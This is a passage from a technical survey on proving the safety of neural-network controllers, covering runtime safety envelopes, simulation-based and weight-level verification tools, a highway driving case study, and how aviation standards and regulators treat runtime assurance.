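Engineers can either cut such a channel, by giving the network its own processor and power supply, or include its worst effect in the model. The second option needs a limit that holds for every network, such as a fuse or current limiter that cuts the supply above 50 watts. Knowing that the network normally uses 30 watts is not enough. With the limit in place, the train's envelope can use the braking rate that remains when the network draws 50 watts.

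Both remedies work only if someone knows that the channel exists. Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties depend on physical states that cannot be observed during operation, so a monitor may not reveal the channel. Some channels also run through people. An operator who trusts the network's display may open a bypass valve by hand, without the envelope checking that action.

### Networks that keep learning

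A proof that never mentions the network's weights survives any change to them.

| Result | After the network changes |
|---|---|
| Safety proved with an arbitrary controller | still holds |
| Progress enforced by a deadline in the envelope | still holds |
| Guarantees to other parts, enforced by an envelope | still hold |
| A bound on how steeply the commands vary | needs a new proof |
| Properties verified on the old weights | need a new proof |
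| Failure rates and thresholds measured in tests | need new tests |

Measured results can become outdated even if the network's code and weights stay the same. Zheng and colleagues note that a shift in operating conditions can invalidate the tests that set a monitor's threshold, even if the system remains safe. They also argue that engineers need not reverify the whole system after an update if the new component meets the same contracts and interface requirements as the old one. When the controller's behaviour is unknown, the only contract is the list of commands, so every update meets it.

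The envelope may change as well. In Adalat and colleagues' system, a learning algorithm chooses among contracts that have already passed the safety check, favouring those that have recently earned the most reward. They prove that this is safe, even if the networks keep learning throughout, as long as the contract changes only between episodes and each episode starts in a state that the new contract covers.

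A real plant seldom restarts, so it needs a different rule for switching envelopes. Suppose one envelope keeps a tank's level between 2 and 10 metres by day, and another keeps it between 4 and 8 metres at night. If the switch to the night envelope comes when the level is 9 metres, the tank starts outside the range covered by the night envelope's proof. Even with the valve closed, the level may take five minutes to fall to 8 metres. If the day envelope stays in force until the level is within the night range, one of the two proofs always applies.

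This covers learning in the controller only. If the same process also updates the plant model or a learned sensor, it changes the premises of the envelope's proof, and the changed premises need new evidence.

### Estimating the missing behaviour from simulator runs

*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool for hybrid systems in which the switches between modes are known but the motion within each mode is available only from a simulator. In automatic emergency braking, a typical case, the code that decides when to brake is short and readable, but the vehicle has hundreds of parameters and no simple equations describe its motion.

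For each mode, DryVR looks for two numbers K and g such that any two runs satisfy

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ K e^(gt) |x(0) − x′(0)|.

Unlike a bisimulation function, this bound lets runs drift apart, because g may be positive. Dividing by the initial distance and taking logarithms gives

ln(|x(t) − x′(t)| / |x(0) − x′(0)|) ≤ gt + ln K.

Each pair of simulated runs gives one point at each moment, plotted against time. The task is to find a straight line above all the points, which linear programming does quickly.

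DryVR then surrounds each simulated run with a tube wide enough, according to the bound, to contain every run that starts nearby. It follows the known switches in order, using the end of each tube as the starting set for the next mode. If no tube touches an unsafe state, it reports "safe". If the result is unclear, it splits the initial states into smaller sets and tries again. On a laptop, it finished every example in under four minutes. It verified one overtaking manoeuvre in 208 seconds, and found a collision when the car in front started closer.

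Fan and colleagues also use simulation relations to show that if one graph of mode switches is safe, so is any graph it simulates. A single check covers only a limited time, but they give a condition under which safety for one pass through the graph implies safety for any number of passes.

The verdict "safe" is sound only if K and g are correct, and the evidence that they are is statistical. According to Fan and colleagues, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the line fails for less than a fraction ε of all points. For ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, that is 1,382 samples. But their proof assumes the line is fixed before sampling, whereas the program fits it to the samples. Allowing for the line's two adjustable numbers raises the requirement to about 1,660.

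In practice, they used far fewer runs. When they tested the bounds on 1,000 new runs per mode, bounds learned from more than 10 runs were correct at 96% of the points, and bounds learned from more than 20 were correct at over 99.9%. These measured results are good, but the formal guarantee is weaker. If each of 20 runs counts as one independent sample, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the bound fails at less than 15% of points.

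DryVR's graph specifies when a switch may happen, but not at which levels or speeds. If the controller is a network whose behaviour is unknown, the graph would have to allow both valve commands every minute, so it would also allow the valve to stay open until the tank overflows. The network and the envelope therefore have to run inside the simulator, and K and g then describe the whole closed loop. A policy that switches abruptly may have no finite K, as in the two runs on either side of zero.

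Sampling can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a network with memory controls the tank well unless its first reading is between 6.000 and 6.001 metres, in which case it holds the valve open permanently. If the starting levels are chosen uniformly at random between 2 and 10 metres, 20 runs have a 99.75% chance of missing the fault, which would leave no evidence that the controller is unsafe. With the envelope in place, the same fault cannot overflow the tank.

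The statistical methods that Samari and colleagues survey have the same limitation, and composition makes it worse. Zheng and colleagues stress that a probabilistic guarantee must keep its assumptions when engineers combine it with other guarantees. Suppose ten parts each have a bound that holds for 99% of sampled pairs of runs, with a one-in-a-million chance that this figure is wrong. The chance that any of the ten figures is wrong is at most one in 100,000. But engineers cannot add the 1% exceptions to get a limit of 10%, because each part now starts from states that its neighbours produce, which may be very different from the states sampled. For an unknown controller, simulator runs are therefore better suited to estimating how often the envelope will intervene, or how long the tank takes to fill, than to replacing the envelope's proof of safety.

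## When the network is fixed: verifying the learned controller itself

Random samples can miss a fault in the network's weights. Once the weights are final, engineers can analyse them directly and try to prove that the network keeps the plant safe without an envelope.

Schilling and Zimmermann showed that reachability is undecidable when a network runs in a loop, so no method can decide every case. Some methods need an invariant in advance, and others analyze the loop over only a limited time.

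### From a proved envelope to a proved network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Their method, VerSAILLE, has four steps. For the tank, they would be:

1. Engineers prove that the envelope keeps the tank safe forever. The proof uses an invariant: whenever a command is due, the level is between 2 and 10 metres.
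2. ModelPlex converts the envelope into a monitor formula, which is true for a level and a command if the envelope permits that command at that level. Here it rules out "open" above 9.5 metres and "close" below 2.5.
3. A network verifier searches the whole invariant for a level at which the network's command makes the formula false.
4. If the verifier proves that no such level exists, the envelope permits every command the network can issue there. The loop with the network then refines the loop with the envelope, so it is also safe forever.

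While a runtime envelope tests one command a minute, VerSAILLE tests the network's commands at every level in advance, so no monitor has to run afterwards.

To make the last step rigorous, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program, called a nondeterministic mirror, in the same logic as the envelope. The safety theorem is then about the network itself, even though the theorem prover doesn't have to process the weights and the network verifier doesn't have to process the differential equations.

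The search in step 3 is decidable for ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative values with zero. This is consistent with the undecidability result because the search covers only one command at a time. The invariant, which engineers have to supply, covers everything that happens later.

The loop may be safe even if the search finds a counterexample. Suppose a network follows the written 6-metre rule between 5 and 7 metres but issues "open" at 9.7. If the tank starts at 6 metres, the level never gets near 9.7, but the search still returns 9.7 as a counterexample because it is inside the invariant. Engineers could repeat the search with a stricter envelope that keeps the level between 5 and 7 metres, and the network would pass.

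Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore added a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curved boundary between straight segments, divides the inputs into pieces and passes each piece to an existing linear verifier. A counterexample may then come from this approximation rather than from the network. Because a ReLU network is linear within each small region of its inputs, Mosaic can replace it there with a linear function and test the exact condition. The combined method is sound and also complete, where complete means that it reports a violation only if there is one.

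### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

In the cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it is closing), and B the strongest braking. The invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/2B, which is essentially the train's stopping condition. Here B = 100, and commands are at most 0.1 seconds apart. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, stopping takes 25²/200 = 3.125 units. If the car holds its speed for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5, and the car can no longer stop in time.

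Teuber and colleagues trained two networks, one with 128 neurons and one with 256. Each analysis took between 47 seconds and five minutes. The larger network chose an unsafe acceleration for about 3% of its inputs, and one such choice, near the state just described, led to a crash in simulation. They then trained the larger network further in two rounds, starting about 13% of the runs in regions where it had failed. The new network passed everywhere except at gaps of up to 0.08 combined with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake could take over.

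The aircraft example is a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses a different network depending on the previous advice, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope from earlier work to check eight of these networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight.

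| Previous advice | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| four stronger versions | unsafe | 5,259 to 11,323 each | 3.66 to 4.89 each |

In one counterexample, the earlier advice was to climb, the network reversed it, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. Two networks passed, but that doesn't make the whole system safe, because new advice switches the system to a different network, possibly one that failed. The analysis also left out the advice "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two that passed.

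In the third example, good test results did not mean the controller was safe. A network steered an airship around obstacles in simulated gusts for 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions cause a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator's uniformly random wind hardly ever produced.

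### Following the closed loop for a limited time

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) converts the network into a hybrid automaton and composes it with the plant's automaton, so that an ordinary reachability tool can analyse both together. This method does not use a safety envelope.

Their conversion works for neurons that apply the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then

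g(0) = 1/2, dg/dt = x·g(1 − g), and g(1) = σ(x).

Running this differential equation for one unit of artificial time therefore computes the neuron's output. Each hidden layer becomes a mode in which the equations for all its neurons run in parallel, and the jump to the next mode applies the next layer's weights.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They split the starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 intervals. For 12 of them, they proved that the car reaches the top within 112 steps with a score of at least 90, the usual pass mark. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. They could not prove this for the remaining interval, and a run from −0.6 scored only 88. In a second test, they proved that a quadrotor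 stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path, close enough to avoid the obstacles.

Both tasks end, so a proof that covers a limited time is enough. Cruise control has no fixed end, and the over-approximation tends to grow with every step. Mitsch argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the time limit would hardly matter in theory, but that in practice over-approximation restricts the guarantees to a few seconds, which is too short to conclude much about a flight of several hours.

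Teuber and colleagues tested four closed-loop tools on the cruise-control network, using 0.009% of the states that their own tool had verified. Only NNV reached a verdict, taking 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of operation. Their own tool verified the retrained network for unlimited time in 124 seconds, though it had the advantage of a ready-made envelope and invariant.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, shows more broadly what closed-loop tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, which cover periods from 0.4 to 40 seconds. One of the tools, CORA, verified 14 of 23 instances, found violations in seven and left two undecided. The longest period it verified was 20 seconds. It could not decide the 40-second benchmark, in which one spacecraft docks with another. Simulated runs looked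 stable, but the enclosure of the reachable states grew too large to be useful. CORA did verify a network balancing a pole on a cart, but only after Sasaki and colleagues shrank the range of starting values to 40% of its size in each dimension.

Training can greatly affect how long these tools take to verify a network. In a benchmark where a robot steers around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training on single points. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on whole sets of nearby states.

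Composition can combine such short proofs into a longer one. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to drive a model racing car in simulation, one for each of five kinds of track segment. For each kind, they chose an entry region and an exit region and used Verisig to check that the car always gets from one to the other without touching a wall. They also required each exit region to fit the entry region of any segment that could come next. The car can then complete any track made of these segments, however long. This resembles assume-guarantee reasoning, except that the parts follow one another in time.

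The car uses another network to recognise the segment from 1,081 laser distances, and that network may be wrong. A sharp turn can look like a straight until the car is close to the corner. The proof for each segment therefore has to cover the controllers that the car might use by mistake.

### Splitting a single step

If engineers have a candidate invariant but no proved envelope, they can still aim for unlimited time. They need to show that one step of the network followed by one step of the plant never leaves the candidate set. General solvers struggle with the network in this check, and specialised network verifiers struggle with the plant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split it in two with a condition that they call a bridge:

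- if the state is in the set, the state and the network's command satisfy the bridge
- if the state and the command satisfy the bridge, the plant's next state is in the set.

For the tank and the set from 2 to 10 metres, the monitor formula could serve as the bridge. A network verifier would check the first condition, and simple arithmetic would check the second. The bridge has to include the level as well as the command, because a list of only the commands that the network might issue would allow "open" at 9.9 metres.

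Zhou and Tripakis compute the bridge automatically. Their algorithm starts with the whole set and bounds the network's outputs over it. If every next state lies inside the set, the proof is complete. If every next state lies outside, the set is not an invariant. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the set into smaller boxes and repeats the test on each, where the bounds are usually tighter.

The test case was a point moving through a two-dimensional maze, with and without random variation in its movement. Checking the whole step at once took 40 to 52 seconds for the smallest network, which had two layers of 32 neurons, and more than an hour for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. The split check took at most 5.2 seconds, even with two layers of 1,024 neurons. It proved the invariant in 17 of 18 cases and disproved it in the other.

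However, the maze is an easy plant. It has two variables and moves in discrete steps, and Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate invariant, a rectangle. Their algorithm halves a box along every dimension, so each split produces four boxes for two variables but 4,096 for twelve. The algorithm could also keep splitting boxes forever.

### Replacing a verified network with a compressed copy

Engineers often compress a network before installing it, for instance by rounding the weights or removing neurons. If the compressed copy were bisimilar to the original, every safety proof for the original would also apply to the copy. A feedforward network has no memory, so two such networks are bisimilar if they give the same output for every input. Zhou and Tripakis mention earlier work that uses SMT solvers to check whether two networks are exactly or approximately equivalent. Approximate equivalence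 is the more realistic aim because rounding usually changes the outputs slightly.

Approximately equal networks do not always produce approximately equal closed loops. Take the plant dx/dt = −2x + u again, with a network whose Lipschitz constant is L and a compressed copy whose output never differs from the original's by more than ε for the same input. If e is the difference between the states of the two loops, then

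d|e|/dt ≤ −(2 − L)|e| + ε.

For L < 2, the states eventually differ by at most ε/(2 − L). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 when L = 1 and rises to 1 when L = 1.9. For L ≥ 2, the inequality gives no lasting bound.

A network that chooses between "open" and "close" by comparing two scores has no such constant, but a safety proof can still hold after compression. Suppose the original's score for "close" exceeds its score for "open" by more than 0.2 at every level above 9.5 metres. If compression changes each score by at most 0.1, the compressed copy still issues "close" at those levels. Its commands may differ from the original's in the middle of the tank, where the two scores are closer, but the envelope permits both commands there.

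Someone still has to prove the bound on the scores. If the proof takes as long as the original verification, engineers may as well verify the compressed network directly.

### A highway network and its simulator

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies both a runtime envelope and network verification to the same problem. The problem comes from a benchmark consisting of a written specification and the highway-env simulator. A network drives a car in a single lane by choosing whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

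In their model, the car in front may brake or accelerate at any moment. The controlled car acts at least once every T seconds, and its brakes deliver at least a rate b and at most a rate B. Let x and v be its position and speed, x₀ and v₀ those of the car in front, and ℓ the length of a car. The invariant requires

x + v²/2b + ℓ < x₀ + v₀²/2B.

The controlled car must therefore be able to stop in time even if its own brakes are at their weakest and the front car's are at their strongest. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with b = 4 and B = 5, the controlled car needs up to 50 metres to stop and the other may need only 40. The distance between their positions must exceed 10 metres plus a car length. Holding speed or accelerating requires more room, because the car may not start braking for another T seconds. Prebet and his co-authors proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that this envelope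 prevents collisions on a trip of any length. They proved a corresponding condition for a car approaching from behind, but checked the networks only for following a car in front.

They could not apply the proof to the networks supplied with the benchmark, because "brake" in the simulator lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and the car then moved towards the new target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. They therefore trained a new network that controlled the acceleration directly, as the specification describes.

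Verifying this network took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions with counterexamples. Simulated runs from these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all the crashes in ordinary traffic. The network had not learned to brake in time because cars in the simulator rarely stop suddenly. It had also trained with brakes that always worked at full strength, although the specification allows weaker ones.

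The study then started 1,000 runs inside the invariant, with the car ahead making emergency stops and the controlled car's brakes at their weakest. The network alone crashed in 996 of them. A monitor that replaced unsafe commands with braking prevented every crash. So did a shield, based on Justified Speculative Control, that chose the permitted command the network rated highest. Both raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47.

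The absence of crashes in these runs is partly an experimental finding, because the proof does not fully explain it. The simulator departed from the model so often that Justified Speculative Control's usual test of the plant would have switched the shield off in most states, so the researchers checked only whether the state was inside the invariant. They also had to adjust the speed limits in this check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range.

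A second network, with two layers of 16 neurons, was trained on far more emergencies, with a 15% chance in each control round that a car would start an emergency stop. The study also simplified the task by assuming constant braking strength. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with emergency stops, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with counterexamples. Runs from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. These counts do not estimate how often the car would crash on the road, because the starting points came from a search for failures.

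In 221 runs the car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The cause was the simulator's use of the Euler method, which treats speed as constant during each time step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 41 metres instead of 40, and with steps of 0.01 seconds it stops after 40.1 metres. Finer steps eliminated these 221 crashes, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

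Prebet and his co-authors conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They treated the model as correct because the written specification supported it, but they acknowledge that other projects may not have such a specification.

### Choosing between verification and a runtime envelope

A network that passes VerSAILLE's check is itself a safe controller for its plant, which a runtime envelope cannot show. The proof still depends on an accurate model, accurate sensors and timely commands. With the tank's margins for waves, sensor error and delay, the verifier would have to show that the network never issues "open" at a reading above 8.9 metres or "close" at a reading below 3.1 metres.

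| Method | Safety proved for | Networks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| VerSAILLE | unlimited time | up to 270 ReLU neurons |
| Verisig | a limited number of steps | 32 sigmoid neurons in Mountain Car |
| CORA at ARCH-COMP | up to 20 seconds | up to 500 neurons among those verified |
| Zhou and Tripakis | unlimited time, in discrete steps | up to 2,048 ReLU neurons |
| Runtime envelope | unlimited time, with the envelope running | any size or kind |

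The network sizes are not directly comparable, because the plants and properties differ. VerSAILLE's theory covers most common kinds of neuron, but the current tool handles only ReLU networks. All of these networks are far smaller than the vision networks that many autonomous cars use, but an envelope can check the commands of those larger networks without analysing their weights.

After retraining, the runtime envelope's proof still holds, but engineers have to redo part or all of any proof about the network. With VerSAILLE, they keep the envelope, the invariant and the monitor formula, and repeat only the search for counterexamples, which took minutes for cruise control and hours for the aircraft. With Verisig, they have to repeat the reachability analysis of the whole loop, because that analysis covers the network and the plant together. With Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm, they can keep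 the candidate invariant but have to compute a new bridge.

Engineers can use the same monitor formula to check the network and to run the envelope. If a network passes the check completely, the envelope never intervenes while the model holds, so it doesn't reduce performance or cause chattering. It still protects the plant if the network's computer fails or someone installs an unverified update. If the network fails the check in a few places, the counterexamples show where to expect interventions. The retrained cruise controller, for example, needs its emergency brake only at very small gaps.

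Mitsch proposes using the formula during training as well. A quantitative version measures how far a command is from being unsafe, and adding it to the reward encourages the network to choose commands that the envelope permits. Engineers would then verify the trained network, use any counterexamples in the next round of training, and keep a monitor running to compare the plant with the model.

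## What regulators and standards mean by certifying such a system

A mathematical certificate, such as a barrier certificate or a proof, shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. When an aviation authority certifies an aircraft, it decides under the law that the design meets safety regulations, relying on evidence from the company responsible for the design. According to the FAA, US regulations require the designer to show that each system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure stay within acceptable limits. A proof about the closed loop can be part of that evidence, but the authority must also judge whether the premises are true of the actual aircraft and will stay true in service.

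### Assurance at design time

The usual route to approval starts with a hazard assessment. Engineers work out what would happen if each function failed or gave wrong results, and classify the worst outcome as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. Each class has a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, and more severe classes require more rigorous evidence.

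For software, much of this evidence consists of tracing each detailed requirement to a more general one. If the tank needed this kind of approval, the requirement that the water stay below 10 metres would lead to a requirement that the envelope close the valve at readings above 8.9 metres. An inspector could then find the line of code that does this. Nobody can trace a network's weights in this way. The usual failure analysis also depends on identifying anomalous behaviour in advance, which the FAA says engineers may be unable to do for a network.

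### Runtime assurance as an alternative

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), designated F3269-21, offers another route. (ASTM is an international standards organisation.) The standard applies to any "complex function" that has not been through the accepted assurance process, such as a learned controller or a commercial part whose source code is unavailable. The designer surrounds this function with four parts that do go through the process:

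- The input manager checks incoming data, for example that a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees and that independent measurements are consistent with each other.
- The safety monitor decides which function should be in control.
- The recovery function is the fallback.
- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

This is a Simplex design with an explicit check on its inputs. ASTM developed it for uncrewed aircraft but allows its use in crewed ones.

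The designer sets an inner limit, at which the monitor switches to the fallback, and an outer limit, beyond which the whole arrangement counts as having failed. For the tank with margins, the inner limits would be 3.1 and 8.9 metres and the outer limits 2 and 10 metres. The distance between each inner limit and its outer limit has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

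The designer must also calculate the system's coverage, the set of states in which some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can deal with it. If monitor i works in the set Mᵢ and recovery function j works in the set Rⱼ, the coverage is

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

The train from *CESAR* is outside its coverage at 20 metres a second with 150 metres left, because its brakes are too weak to stop it in time, whatever the monitor does. With 201 metres left it is within coverage, but one more second of acceleration would take it outside. Coverage alone is therefore not enough, and ASTM also requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within it. A controlled invariant set would be a natural way to show this, though the standard does not require a mathematical proof.

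The monitor may watch the complex function's commands, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both. The fallback may use only checked data, must have a command ready when it is selected, and must keep the system within its outer limits. Switching must not cause a harmful jolt. ASTM also advises designers to prevent chattering and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. An aircraft may have several such arrangements, provided they do not compete for the same output, as the two tanks' envelopes did for one valve.

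Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the parts surrounding a complex function must meet the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. If a fault in the controller could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A. Most of the evidence then concerns a few fixed rules instead of a network. They warn against mistaking runtime assurance for a way to certify complex flight controllers. It makes the operation safe by bounding the controller, and a proof with an arbitrary controller establishes no more than that.

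ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and replaced it in 2021 with an edition it still lists as active. The revision added designs with several monitors, which need a rule for resolving conflicting recommendations.

### Whether the controller still needs evidence

ASTM presents runtime assurance as a possible replacement for design-time assurance of the complex function. Brat and Pai (2023) disagree in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, which gives preliminary recommendations written for NASA to inform the FAA and standards bodies. They say designers must still assure the controller, and they see that assurance as a further layer of defence against hazardous interactions between the parts.

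This still matters even though the safety proof covers every controller, because the proof's premises can fail and a bad controller relies on them more often. Suppose the tank's fallback fails once in every 10,000 calls, perhaps because the valve sticks. With a poor network that needs the fallback every five minutes, the first failure comes after about five weeks on average, compared with more than 800 years for a good network that needs it once a month.

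On the monitor and the fallback, the two documents largely agree. Brat and Pai recommend making the monitor as independent of the controller as possible, so that a fault in one does not disable the other. A network that shares a processor or a battery with its envelope would be hard to reconcile with this. They also recommend:

- stating the safety properties precisely, and in a formal logic if possible
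- verifying that the fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor might call on it
- checking that the operating conditions assumed during development match the real ones
- including the monitor's own faults in the hazard assessment, since a false alarm can also cause harm

ASTM and the FAA also differ on updates to the network. One aim of the ASTM revision was to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after the first approval with few changes to that approval. This is consistent with the safety proof, which holds for any weights. The FAA's version-by-version assurance, however, applies even to an update that changes only the training data.

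The gap is wider for systems that keep learning in service, because an envelope solves the mathematical problem of continued learning sooner than the regulatory one. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one of the standard's worked examples, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Runtime assurance overrides its unsafe manoeuvres, and the pilot serves as a second fallback. The FAA gives such systems a lower priority and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. In 2024 it expected their assurance to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, but thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems with fixed networks might be possible in three to five years.

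### A black box at the highest assurance level

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), one of two FAA-sponsored reports published that summer, assesses ways of verifying learned systems, including runtime assurance and planned responses to failures. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

The July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), applies one possible process to a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and on each wing feed three separate perception units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unusual images and a trained network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between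 them. A flight management system compares the three estimates and sends corrections to the autopilot. The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

Its safety argument uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual evidence for software:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely capture what the system should do.
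- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that do not. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to identify every behaviour of the black-box component that could contribute to a hazard and, for each one, to write a requirement that mitigates it, either on that component or on one downstream. A wrong estimate counts as such a behaviour even if the network works as well as anyone could expect, since no network is right about every new image.

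One example of a requirement on the component is that its training data must include all known variations, apart from deliberate attacks, that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions. An example of a downstream requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

The downstream check resembles a safety envelope because both use fixed rules to guard against a network that nobody can fully analyse. But this network acts as a sensor, so a proof must assume some limits on its output. If three units err in the same way, their estimates agree and the check detects no error. This could happen at night if all three used the publicly available network in the study. Its combined squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. An announcement also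 does not steer the aircraft, and in one of the two scenarios no human could take over.

Paul and colleagues describe the triple redundancy as a simple illustration. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition, and they leave open how to estimate a network's probability of failure or detect its failures in operation.

### An override already in service

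The US Air Force already uses an automatic override, the ground-collision system Auto GCAS, on its F-16s. It leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, then flies a roll-and-pull manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. ASTM uses Auto GCAS as a worked example of runtime assurance, but the system overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The standard classes the pilot as an "unassured function" because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

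Brat and Pai call the system an award-winning example but do not say how many crashes it has prevented. Even a long list of successes would be limited evidence for a learned controller, because it would only show that the manoeuvre works from the situations human pilots get into. A network might approach the ground more often, or at angles and speeds that no pilot would choose.

The system helps with one of three questions that the FAA wants research on runtime assurance to answer: if the backup can guarantee safety, why not use it all the time? An aircraft that only rolls and pulls up cannot fly a mission, just as the written 6-metre rule cannot fill the tank to 8 metres. The other two questions, whether engineers designed the model behind the evaluation correctly and how confident anyone can be that the backup will work, concern the premises of a safety proof.

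### European proposals

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The 2025 proposal was a draft, so designers could not yet use it to claim credit for a non-learned monitor.

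EASA's framework will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and restrict adaptive or continuous learning, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. If such a restriction applies to a controller, proving that its safety envelope works under continuous learning does not remove the restriction.

Industry standards for the networks themselves are also incomplete. A joint American and European committee, formed in 2019, is writing guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. By August 2025 it had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

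### Evidence for the premises

The safety proof for the tank has five premises. An authority that followed the principles in these documents would want evidence for all five, though the kind of evidence would vary.

| Premise | Evidence an authority could ask for |
|---|---|
| Model | measurements of how far the real plant departs from the model, across all its operating conditions |
| Envelope | the proof, and evidence that the installed software carries out the proved rules |
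| Sensors | error limits for each sensor, and checks that detect faulty readings |
| Timing | the longest delay from a sensor reading to the end of a recovery |
| Channel | an analysis showing that no other part can command the plant or disable the envelope |

Mathematics can support the envelope premise more than the others. But the authority would also examine the hazard assessment used to list the unsafe states, because the proof does not cover hazards missing from that list.

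The sensor premise has precedents in aviation. Brat and Pai describe satellite navigation receivers that use redundant signals to check whether their measurements are consistent, and alert the crew when a signal is faulty. Engineers can support the timing and channel premises by measuring delays, inspecting the wiring and separating the processors. The model premise is harder to support, because the plant may meet conditions in service that nobody measured.

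Authorities accept some probability of failure, and the hazard assessment sets the acceptable level for each class of failure. Engineers can compare that level with a limit derived from the proof. If the proof is correct, an accident of the kind it covers can happen only if at least one premise fails. The probability of such an accident is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise fails, even if the failures are related. For example, if five premises each fail with a probability of one in a million per hour, the limit is five in a million per hour.

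The network's quality is not a term in this sum, but it can affect the terms. A valve that has to close every five minutes wears out sooner than one that closes once a month, so a failure rate measured with one network may be too low for another.
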